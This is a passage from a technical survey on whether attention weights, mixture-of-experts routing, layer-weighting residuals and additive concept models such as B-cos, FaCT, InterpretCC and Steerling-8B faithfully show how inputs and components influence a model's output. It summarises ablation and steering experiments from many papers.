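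Sequences for topics had much less effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion sequence from Chinese words and forced it on 60 neutral English prompts. The probability of English religious words was 7.1 times as high as with a random sequence, but still only 0.8%. A money sequence raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold, but the model wrote no more of them than with a random sequence. Of nine topics, the effect was strong for religion and money, weak for law, and not reliable for the other six.

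The intervention is also stronger than anything the router normally does. The top expert usually has a weight of about 0.42, and the added constant raised this to about 0.96. When the researchers set the religion experts' weights to 0.42 before rescaling, religious words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, though the increase was not significant on a second word list. The effect disappeared when they set the weights to one eighth, an equal share for each of the eight experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that the ordinary training loss depends only on the route a token took. A forced route can therefore fail the validity condition.

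Forcing the model to use an expert shows what that expert can do, but not whether the model relied on it. To test this, Athmaram and colleagues removed one target expert that the router had chosen by itself, and compared the result with removing another selected expert. They found no reliable selective drop for religion, where the difference in the probability of relevant words was −0.26 percentage points (confidence interval −0.62 to 0.04), or for clock times, though the model was already 99.98% certain of the times. Other experts may compensate when only one is removed, and nobody has yet removed a whole sequence in this way.

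*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) intervenes more gently, replacing one selected expert with an unselected one at up to three layers and letting the model recompute the weights by its usual rule. The prediction target is the effect on the output, including the effect of any routing changes in later layers.

### Steering and blocking single experts

Single experts can also have large and specific effects, which fits the view of Herbst and colleagues that experts are coherent units. The clearest demonstration is in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), which uses small models designed to make experts simple. The models have 76–84 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of one other direction $v_e$. Multiplying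 $v_e$ by the output vector of every token shows which words the expert promotes. For one expert, the top words were "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the four experts at the smallest angles to the token. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered the model by moving the token's position towards a chosen expert. Across 44 prompts, steering towards a time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321%. Blocking a place expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%, and replacing its output direction lowered that probability by 46%, with no change on unrelated prompts.

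Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because the router chooses only four of 1,024 experts and would rarely have chosen the random one. Blocking a different expert that the router had chosen would be a better comparison. For number words and connectives such as "moreover", blocking the labelled expert also had almost no effect, because the router seldom chose it on the test prompts.

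Steering does not require an angle-based router and can have effects of a similar size with an ordinary linear one. In a model with a linear router, steering raised the probability of place words by 293%, compared with 107% for time words with the angle-based router in the same experiment. These figures don't show which router is easier to steer, because they are for different categories of words. Finding the right expert took extra test prompts with the linear router.

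Ternovtsii and Bilak found that only about 15% of their experts had top words from a single clear category and 65% were moderately polysemantic, although they call the experts monosemantic by construction. Even one simple direction can promote unrelated words.

In their experiments on pairs of experts, steering towards a time expert in one layer and a number expert in a later layer raised time words by 513% and number words by 18%, close to the 567% and 19% from steering towards each expert alone. If such effects generally add up, much of what a sequence does could be explained expert by expert, without assigning a separate meaning to the whole sequence. But this was only one pair in a small model, and the effects interfered strongly when the two experts were in the same layer.

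### Informative routing with mixed effects

A trace can identify the reason for a choice even when the effects of that choice are hard to separate. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mixture of Wide Experts* with a task in which they knew the hidden cause of every example. Each example had one of 32 causes, which made some of 256 observed bits and some of 128 target bits likely to be on. The model received only the observed bits and had to predict the target bits, so it needed to infer the cause.

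One experiment compared two designs, each with 32 experts, four of which ran at a time. In the standard design, every expert can change all 128 numbers of the hidden state. In a mixture of wide experts, each expert reads the whole hidden state but can change only its own four numbers. Both designs predicted 97.8% of the bits correctly.

The selected experts were about equally informative about the cause in both designs, but their effects differed. They carried 2.97 nats of information in the standard design and 3.01 in the new one. Identifying one of 32 equally common causes takes 3.47 nats. The overlap between the experts' contributions was 0.0096 in the standard design and exactly zero in the new one, as its construction guarantees. Setting one group of four numbers to zero caused damage across a narrower range of causes in the new design.

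That ablation favours the new design in one respect, because a group of four numbers belongs to a single expert in the new design but to no particular expert in the standard one. The ablation shows where the effects end up in the hidden state, but it doesn't show that switching off a whole standard expert would damage many causes.

Mankash and colleagues then trained language models with 768 experts per layer, each responsible for one number. A language model described each number from passages where it was high, then judged whether that description fitted new passages better than another number's description did. The 768-expert model scored 0.523 on average, against 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for a standard mixture of experts. Randomly rotating the standard model's output gave 0.289, so its individual numbers were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. The standard model predicted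 text better, with a loss of 2.22 against 2.417, so the 768-expert model's perplexity was about 22% higher. The standard model also had a third more parameters and used 3.3% more computation.

In one example, the wide-expert model completed "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". Setting four related numbers to zero lowered the logit of "degrees" by 1.79, far more than zeroing almost any random set from the same layers did. But the probability of "degrees" fell only from 0.715 to 0.670. It would have fallen to about 0.30 if the logits of competing tokens had stayed the same, so the ablation must have lowered those too, and most of the drop in the logit was not specific to "degrees".

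### Reading a reasoning model's state from its routing log

*Beyond the Trace* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses routing to estimate what is going on in a model while it works through a long problem. The method begins with the model's hidden states. The Jacobian lens, developed by Gurnee and co-workers, compares a hidden state with directions linked to words the model could later write. Chen and colleagues group similar directions into 64 families and average each family into one axis. This gives J64, a set of 64 readings such as "caution", "arithmetic" and "constraint". They named the axes afterwards, and 26 mark a type of text, such as digits or another language, more than a concept.

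Computing J64 for a finished solution requires running the text through the model again to recover its hidden states. R64 estimates the same readings from the routing log. For each expert in three layers, the researchers add up its weights over a solution and divide by the number of tokens. They also record how evenly each layer's router spread its weight. For gpt-oss-20b, this gives 99 numbers $x_j$, and R64 predicts reading $k$ as

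$$\hat z_k = b_k + \sum_j B_{kj}\, x_j$$

The researchers fit the coefficients by ridge regression, which penalises large values, and test them on questions left out of the fitting. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning effort, the median correlation between R64 and J64 ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. It was near zero when they shuffled the routing logs among solutions. A correlation of 0.69 means R64 accounts for about half of the variation in a reading.

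Shuffling routing logs among all solutions is an easy test to pass, because it also breaks the link between routing and the question. Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test on gpt-oss-20b, first removing the variation that a solution's words and length could predict. Routing then explained about 8% of the remaining variation, and 1–2% when they swapped logs among solutions to the same question. Routing carries information about the individual solution that its text doesn't, but much less than the headline correlations suggest.

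Adding R64 to a model that used only word counts improved predictions of whether a solution was correct by nearly as much as adding J64. For choosing the best of 64 solutions, however, the raw routing numbers worked as well as R64. The 64 readings therefore add names to the routing numbers but no predictive power, and the names come from the hidden states. Interpreting the log requires calibrating it against hidden states for each model, and the axes of one model don't correspond to those of another.

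Chen and colleagues changed the routing of gpt-oss-20b in two small experiments. In the first, they promoted experts whose outputs pushed the hidden state towards readings linked to splitting a problem into cases. Accuracy fell from 38% to zero, and it fell just as far when they promoted unrelated experts by the same amount. But only the targeted change produced long lists of numbered cases, up to 100 in one solution, and this difference is good evidence that the readings describe something the experts influence. In the second, they suppressed five experts that the model used more in wrong solutions. On twelve problems, accuracy was 40.6%, compared with 38.0% for the unmodified model and 35.9% when they altered random experts. These differences are too small to establish an improvement.

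The experts that changed a reading were not the ones that best predicted it. For example, the reading "hover" is high when the model lingers on a problem without carrying out a step. The expert whose output most consistently pushed towards hover ranked 80th of 96 by the size of its coefficient in R64. Frequently used experts tend to get large coefficients because their use varies with the reading, so a large coefficient doesn't mean that changing the expert would change the reading.

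## Whether a larger attention or routing weight means more influence

People examine attention weights more often than any other by-product of the forward pass, because each word gets a number that software can show as shading over the text. Darker words then look as if they mattered more to the answer.

A larger weight alone doesn't establish more influence. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to one token's vector, (0.1, 0), and 0.1 to another's, (0, 5). The weighted sum is (0.09, 0.5), so most of it comes from the token with the smaller weight. Routing weights on experts have the same limitation.

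### Altering the weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examines whether attention faithfully explains a prediction. It assumes that, for this to be true, the weights must agree with other measures of importance and different weights must lead to different predictions.

Most of the models used a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text forwards and backwards and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer averaged the hidden states, and a final layer made the prediction from that average.

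The weights failed the first condition. On film reviews, their rank correlation averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving out each word, where 1 would mean the same order. In a simpler model that doesn't mix words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing lowers the correlation. The hidden state at "waste" can carry information from every other word in the review, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone. Noise from the many irrelevant words could explain some of the disagreement, but it should also have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally much better.

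To test the second condition, they changed the weights of trained models and kept the hidden states fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Shuffling them at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006, and by searching, they found weights that highlighted "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many examples in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where moving attention away from a few telltale words changed the prediction, probably because those words determine it.

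### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the parts of a model that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights one example at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

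Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced the models to weight all words equally. This barely changed performance on two news datasets (F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so they dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the models from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely between runs, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

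Next, they trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and the distance between their weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.693. This confirms that very different weights can support the same predictions, even when a single model has to produce the weights for every example.

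Their last test gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees every word in isolation. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
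| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights highlight words useful for the task, and on three of the four datasets the adversary's weights are much worse at this. This doesn't show how the LSTM reached its answer, though. On full film reviews, the adversary predicted as well as the original with weights that misled the simple network, so an LSTM can be accurate without focusing its attention on useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation wanted, plausible or faithful, and they advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful one.

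### The case for saliency

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked what people wanted attention to explain. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal was to find the input words most relevant to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer. They argue that saliency methods are better for this purpose because a gradient covers the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where information from different words may already have mixed. Reading attention weights takes less computation, but most of the saliency methods they discuss need only one extra backward pass.

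Pruthi and co-workers trained models to put little attention on certain forbidden words while still relying on them. An auditor who read only the attention weights would miss that reliance.

Their argument is convincing for the goal they state, though they acknowledge that saliency methods have problems too, such as relying on inputs unlike any in training. They also note that most of the dispute was about text classifiers, which hardly need attention, whereas translation gets much worse when the attention weights are made equal. The weights also show directly which tokens a head drew on, which a saliency map of the input doesn't.

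### Heads that predict influence

Language models now have hundreds or thousands of heads, and a common shortcut is to average their weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that such averages are accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. Their method, AT2, instead learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a passage $s$ is

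$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to the passage while the model writes its answer. To find the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$, the researchers remove random parts of the input in a set of training examples and fit the scores to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. After that, a new text needs no removals.

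AT2 performed about as well as methods that run new ablations for every example, with a fraction of the computation. When one model answered a question about field goals in an American football game, a head in layer 19 attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two other heads attended to words that seemed unrelated. Averaging attention across heads would mix all three. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image, and its predictor takes 1,152 weights per region as input.

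Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but it takes ablations to learn which heads to trust. The resulting scores combine the recorded weights with a calibration done afterward.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised the attention on these tokens by 16–24%. This had no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In a third model, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A larger LLaMA model may have become worse, but they tested it with only two random seeds. They confirmed the increase in attention only over a distance of five tokens, but tested behaviour over distances of 40 to 90.

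They conclude that average attention reflects what a model does but doesn't determine it. The experiment supports this for averages, but it doesn't show that specific heads are unimportant. Kamath and colleagues reversed the answer about the banana by changing only the queries of certain heads.

### Size and direction

In the example at the start of this section, the second token dominated because its vector was so much longer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include length and direction in the score. If a token has attention weight $\alpha_j$ and brings the vector $v_j$, and the layer's total output is $o$, its contribution weight is

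$$c_j = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_j)$$

The last factor is 1 if the vector points the same way as the output, 0 if it is perpendicular, and negative if it points against the output. Contribution weights add up to 1. In the example, they are 0.03 and 0.97, although the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

The difference between attention weight and influence is large in real models. Language models often put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. In the heads of Llama 3.1 8B that Cunningham and Muça Cirone show, this token contributes very little to the output.

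They then removed tokens' vectors from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention was the least accurate predictor of which removals would do the most harm. Multiplying it by the vector's length improved accuracy, and including direction as well worked best. Their main tests left out the sink tokens, for which weight and contribution differ most, because removing them would distort the comparison.

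A contribution weight is an exact share of one layer's output but not of the final answer, because later layers may be unaffected by the main direction of that output and depend instead on a small component in a different direction.

### Weights over earlier layers

A newer design gives models weights over their own earlier layers. In an ordinary transformer, each attention or MLP stage receives the token's embedding, the vector that first represents the token, plus the outputs of all the earlier stages, each counted once. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced this sum with a weighted average:

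$$x_l = \sum_i \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{e^{q_l^\top \mathrm{norm}(v_i)}}{\sum_j e^{q_l^\top \mathrm{norm}(v_j)}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding or an earlier output, and $q_l$ is a learned vector for stage $l$. That vector is the same for every token, but the weights vary from token to token because the outputs do.

Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so Block Attention Residuals sums the outputs within blocks. One 48-billion-parameter model has 54 stages in nine blocks, so each stage draws on at most ten sources, including the embedding. Kimi's open 2.8-trillion-parameter model, K3, uses Attention Residuals, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version.

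These weights are part of the forward pass, so a log can record which earlier layers each stage drew on. The Kimi Team plotted them for a smaller model, found that each stage usually gave the most weight to its immediate predecessor, and took this as a sign that recent layers are the main pathway for information. But a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a larger contribution, which is also a problem with shading words by their attention weights. The formula normalises the vectors when it computes the weights but not when it blends them, so if two sources have equal weight and one vector is five times as long, the longer one adds five times as much.

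### Readable weights with nothing learned

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether such weights show influence. The study used two models, each with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. One learned during training how much weight to give each earlier layer. The control was an ordinary transformer that Javadov loaded into the same software after training.

In the control, every $q_l$ is zero, and the software adds a constant of 3 to the score of the current block. With $S$ sources, the weight of the current block is therefore

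$$\alpha_{\text{current}} = \frac{e^3}{S - 1 + e^3}$$

and the other sources share the rest equally. This gives 0.953 with two sources and 0.742 with eight, whatever the input. The average over the model's layers should be 0.840, and Javadov measured 0.840. A heat map of these weights would look like a preference for recent layers, but the preference comes from a default setting in the software.

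Each of 200 prompts paired two to four names with words, such as Alice with "red" and Bob with "circle", then asked for the word paired with one of the names. The model scored four candidate answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The trained model was right on 54% of the prompts and the control on 56%.

Javadov measured a source's influence by setting its weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to add up to 1, and calculating the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the source with weight 0.3 changes the other two weights to about 0.86 and 0.14.

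In the control, removing the current block worsened performance by 8.24, and removing any other group of sources had almost no effect. Weight and influence therefore agreed, even though the weights contained nothing the model had learned. They agreed only roughly, because the current block had the same weight of 0.840 in attention and MLP stages, yet removing it worsened performance by 2.64 in attention stages and 8.82 in MLP stages.

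### The mismatch in the trained model

Javadov sorted the trained model's sources into four groups. The table gives each group's average weight and how much worse the model performs when that group is removed from only one kind of stage.

| Source | Weight in attention stages | Cost | Weight in MLP stages | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older finished blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
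| Latest finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In MLP stages, the current block has more than twice the embedding's weight, but removing the embedding lowered the log-probability of the correct answer five times as much (6.38 against 1.25). The probability itself typically fell by a factor of about 590 when the embedding was removed and 3.5 when the current block was removed. The latest finished block has about 0.09 of the weight in both kinds of stage, and removing it had no detectable effect.

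The embedding shows the clearest mismatch between weight and influence. Its weight is nearly the same in both kinds of stage, but removing it does about 50 times as much damage in the MLP stages.

For this model, the weights would still have been a reasonable way to shortlist sources to test. In both kinds of stage, the two sources with the most weight are also the two whose removal hurts performance the most, though in the opposite order.

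Some of the mismatch may also come from how Javadov measured the weights. The table's weights are averages over all layers, but all of the damage from removing the embedding from MLP stages arises in the first third of the network. Fewer sources exist there, so the embedding's weight in those layers may be well above 0.228. Javadov also recorded the weights only at the last token and only for prompts that the model answered correctly, whereas the removals weren't limited to that token and the damage was measured over all 200 prompts. The results are therefore strong evidence against reading influence from average weights, but weaker evidence against reading it from the weight of one stage at one token.

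### Redundant sources

Some algebra shows what this kind of removal measures. Let $x$ be a stage's input, and let $w$ and $v$ be the weight and vector of the source to remove. Rescaling the remaining weights changes the input by

$$x' - x = \frac{w}{1 - w}\,(x - v)$$

The change from removing a source depends on its weight and on how far it differs from the blend. If the source is nearly the same as the blend, removing it does almost nothing, however large its weight. At the average weights in MLP stages, the factor that depends on weight is 1.52 for the current block and 0.30 for the embedding, so the average weights don't explain why removing the embedding does more harm. The embedding may differ more from the other sources, the early stages may be more sensitive to what it carries, or its weight may be higher in those stages.

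Redundancy among hidden states may also explain part of the 2019 results. If an LSTM's hidden states are all similar, any set of attention weights produces nearly the same average, so shuffling the weights changes little. Bastings and Filippova cite Mohankumar and co-workers, who found that LSTM hidden states are very similar and trained models to have more diverse ones. Changing the attention weights in those models altered the predictions more easily.

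*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports a related problem with weights over layers. When the sources are running totals of everything computed so far, neighbouring sources are almost identical and get almost identical scores. In the deep layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the largest weight fell to about 0.2, so the weights hardly favoured any source. The largest weight rose to about 0.6 when each source contained only what a layer or block had added. Some of this redundancy may be specific to the version that Luo and colleagues built, because the Kimi Team's formula already uses separate outputs. But the redundancy could also affect Javadov's two models, which come from code that Luo published.

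### What the removals leave open

Javadov tested one model of each kind, on an artificial task that both models got wrong almost half the time. The study didn't include a model that started as an ordinary transformer and learned its weights later, so it can't show that such weights become informative only when a model trains with them from the start.

Removing a source can also exaggerate its influence. A softmax never gives a source a weight of exactly zero, so the model never ran without its embedding during training. Part of the effect of 6.38 may come from this unfamiliar state rather than from losing the information about the names and words.

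The lack of effect from removing the latest finished block is also ambiguous, because other sources may carry the same information and make up for its absence. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that neither a positive nor a null result from removing a single attention head can be taken at face value. It recommends using a measure sensitive to small changes and comparing the result with matched removals on examples that researchers didn't use to choose the head. Javadov's log-probabilities are sensitive to small changes, but the study doesn't compare each removal with the removal of an equal amount of weight from randomly chosen sources. Javadov suggests activation patching as a stronger test of whether the model uses the block.

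## Models trained to give exact attributions

A model's weights over words, experts or layers reliably measure influence only after someone calibrates them against the effects of removing those components. Some designers try to avoid this step by building a model whose output is a sum of parts, so that they can read each part's contribution directly. Even when the contributions add up exactly to the output, they can give a wrong prediction of the effect of a change, and a part's label can misdescribe what it represents.

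### One linear map for each input

Once its gates have settled, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input plus constants from the biases. B-cos networks, which Böhle and co-workers introduced in 2022, drop the biases and replace the gate with a factor that depends on an angle. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, give the output of each unit as

$$f(x) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

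where $\hat w$ is the unit's weight vector, rescaled to length 1, and $B$ sets how strongly the unit penalises a mismatch. For an input of a given length, the output is largest when the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that the network needs to detect, which makes maps of them easier to read.

For any one input, the cosine factor is just a number. Each layer then amounts to multiplying by a matrix, and the product of these matrices is a single matrix $\tilde W(x)$ for the whole network:

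$$\ell_y = \sum_i \tilde W(x)_{y,i}\, x_i$$

Each pixel gets its own term, and the terms add up to the logit with nothing left over.

Even with this guarantee, an input feature can get no credit and still affect the output. For a single unit with $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the product of weights and input is 3, the cosine is 3/5, and the output is 1.8. The matrix for this input is (0.6, 0), so $x_1$ gets all the credit. But setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights.

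| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos split | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion, zero baseline | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The B-cos split is a fixed-route attribution because it holds the cosine at its recorded value. Gradient times input lets the cosine vary, and its attributions also sum to the output, so more than one split is exact. In this example, the B-cos split correctly predicts the effect of removing $x_1$, while gradient times input gives the closer estimate for $x_2$.

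### Concepts inside an image network

A pixel map shows which parts of a photograph contributed to the output, but not which concepts they represent. FaCT adds concepts by placing a sparse autoencoder inside a B-cos network. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so all information from that layer reaches the output through the concepts. Because the encoder has no biases and the layers on both sides are B-cos layers, concept contributions add up exactly to the logit, and pixel contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. Researchers more usually attach an autoencoder to a finished model and then estimate how much each feature matters.

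For one photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. A later concept that responds to wheels is also used for other classes. All classes share the same concepts, so a user can compare the reasons for a wrong answer with the reasons for the right one.

The trace explains FaCT's output, not that of the original network without the autoencoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction is approximate, so the two networks can give different logits. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet stays competitive, that its concept contributions outperform approximate measures of concept importance, and that users found its concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

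FaCT's concepts aren't named in advance, so people have to look at the highlighted pixels and decide what they have in common. Comparing concepts with human annotations of object parts doesn't work well, because annotators may not have marked a ship's mast or the white blaze on a dog's face. The researchers instead use features from DINOv2, a separate vision network, to score how similar the regions a concept highlights are across images, then subtract the score of a random concept. This avoids the gaps in the annotations, but a high score shows only that DINOv2 represents the highlighted regions similarly.

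### Choosing features before predicting

InterpretCC takes a simpler approach, which is to let the model see less. In Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, one network reads all the features and selects a few, and a second network predicts from those alone. The selector keeps every feature whose score passes a threshold, so it can use more features for harder cases. A second version works with groups of features. Each group has its own expert, and the output is

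$$y = \sum_i G_i(x)\, f_i(x_{\text{group } i})$$

where $G_i(x)$ is the selector's weight for group $i$, and is zero for most groups.

One task was to predict whether students would pass an online course, from 45 measures of their activity in the first 40% of it. People or a language model can group these measures by aspects such as effort and regularity. The intended explanation is that the model selected only two aspects, regularity and video watching, and used nothing else.

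Unselected features can still affect the whole model's prediction, because the selector reads every feature. Suppose the selector sends only the number of video clicks for students it predicts will pass, and only the number of forum posts for students it predicts will fail. The second network can then predict the outcome from which feature it receives, regardless of the value. The predictions would be accurate, but the explanation would name a feature whose value made no difference. Jethani and co-workers described this problem in 2021 for selectors and predictors that are trained together. They proposed scoring the selected features with a separate predictor trained on random subsets of features, so that it has not learned to infer the outcome from the selector's choices.

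Another check is to keep the same selection of features but replace the student's number of video clicks with another student's. If the prediction never changes, it depends on which features were selected, not on the number of clicks.

In the version with groups, hidden information can also affect the output through the weights. If the video expert returns 2 and its weight is 0.9, it adds 1.8 to the output. A change in forum activity could lower the weight to 0.6 and the contribution to 1.2, even though the forum group is switched off.

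InterpretCC matched or beat an ordinary network in 15 of 16 comparisons across eight datasets. It did worse only on breast cancer data when selecting single features, with an accuracy of 78.2% against the ordinary network's 89.7%, though the version that selects groups of features reached 94.9%. In a study with 56 teachers, participants found its explanations more useful and easier to act on than those of other designs with built-in explanations. Neither result rules out a selector that encodes the answer, since such a selector would also be accurate and give short explanations.

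### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B applies the additive idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, also ran the tests.

The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It rewrites the hidden state $h$ as

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers 33,732 named concepts, each with a learned vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second covers 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Multiplying each part by the output vector $W_y$ splits the logit:

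$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

For each token, the final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, so an explanation has at most 160 terms plus the residual.

To get the concept names, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages. It produced about 500 million tags, which they clustered, filtered and merged into a list of concepts. A smaller model then labelled the 11 billion passages of the training text. Steerling learned to predict both these labels and the text.

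The labels apply to passages and not to single tokens. During training, the probability that a passage contains concept $c$ is

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

where $t$ runs over the masked tokens in the passage. One high activation is enough, and the formula doesn't depend on where it occurs. The model could activate "sports" at a comma and still satisfy this part of its training, so a high score at one token is weak evidence that this token expresses the concept.

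### What the exact sum guarantees

Exactness alone is not evidence that the concepts explain anything, because the software computes the residual by subtracting the concepts from $h$. The two always add up to $h$, whatever the concepts are. For example, if the logit is 6 and random concept scores contribute 40, the residual contributes −34 and the sum is still exact.

The predicted effect of an edit also depends on whether the software recomputes the residual. Suppose "sports" contributes 1.2 to a logit of 6, other concepts contribute 4 and the residual contributes 0.8. Switching "sports" off lowers the logit to 4.8 if the residual stays at its recorded value. If the software recomputes the residual from the same $h$, the residual rises to 2 and the logit stays at 6.

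Training gives the concepts real work by randomly dropping part of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. A separate penalty pushes the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss. Madsen and colleagues measure the result as the concepts' share of the logit:

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

The average was 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% after it. The measure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show the share that passes through named concepts alone. Contributions of 0.5 from named concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and 0.8 from the residual would give 87%, although the named share is only 8%. Because the measure uses absolute values, it can also hide cancellation. If the named concepts add 4, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 89%, but the whole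 logit equals the residual.

The researchers kept the residual. Removing it altogether raises the measure to 100% by construction, but in a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, from about 36% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing.

None of their four interpretability metrics compares a predicted change in a logit with a measured one. Edits at the concept layer don't need such a test as long as the residual stays fixed, because the change in the logit follows from the algebra. The steering experiments instead add a concept's vector to the hidden states at several transformer layers, so later layers transform it before it reaches the exact sum.

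These experiments show that the vectors influence what the model writes. The average strength of the target concept in the text, scored from 0 to 2, was 0.03 without steering, 1.07 with steering, and 0.91 when a prompt named the concept. Steered text was less fluent than prompted text, scoring 0.97 against 1.59. About a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Training the model to respond to steering raised the concept score to 1.25 and fluency to 1.06. Steering scores don't measure whether a contribution of 1.2 is correct.

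### Making a missing word familiar

Steerling is a masked diffusion model, trained to fill in text in which a random share of the tokens has been masked. It generates text by starting with a block of 64 masks and filling them in step by step. Its training therefore covers inputs with missing words, as the validity condition requires. During instruction tuning, Madsen and colleagues also masked words in the user's prompt, which wasn't done for LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model. This keeps the model able to handle masks in the part of the text that users most want explained.

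One paper defines a word's importance as the effect of masking it, but its system calculates importance with integrated gradients, using the mask's vector as the baseline. The paper's formula moves one word's vector at a time. If the software holds the other words fixed, the gradients add up to the effect of masking that word, apart from numerical error. Masking the word directly would give the same result with less computation. If all the words move together, as is usual for this method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real prompt and a fully masked one.

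The paper argues that the attribution path passes through states the model saw in training. This is true of the path's two endpoints, but masked training never shows the model a vector halfway between a word and a mask. Direct masking is therefore better justified than the gradient method used in its place.

Too much masking can harm a model. During pretraining, the average share of masked tokens rose from about 20% to 80%, and scores on the MMLU exam began to fall around the midpoint. In a later comparison from the same checkpoint, training with evenly distributed masking rates brought the score to 41.6%, while continued heavy masking left it at 28.0%, close to the score expected from guessing. The final base model reached 46.4%.

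Steerling also retrieves training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues present this as a search for similar text, not as evidence of what caused the output. They say the similarity should come from the model's own representation, but their index holds vectors from a different model, and a third network translates between the two. This part of the explanation therefore comes less directly from Steerling's own computation than the concept sum does.

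### When a concept score carries more than its label

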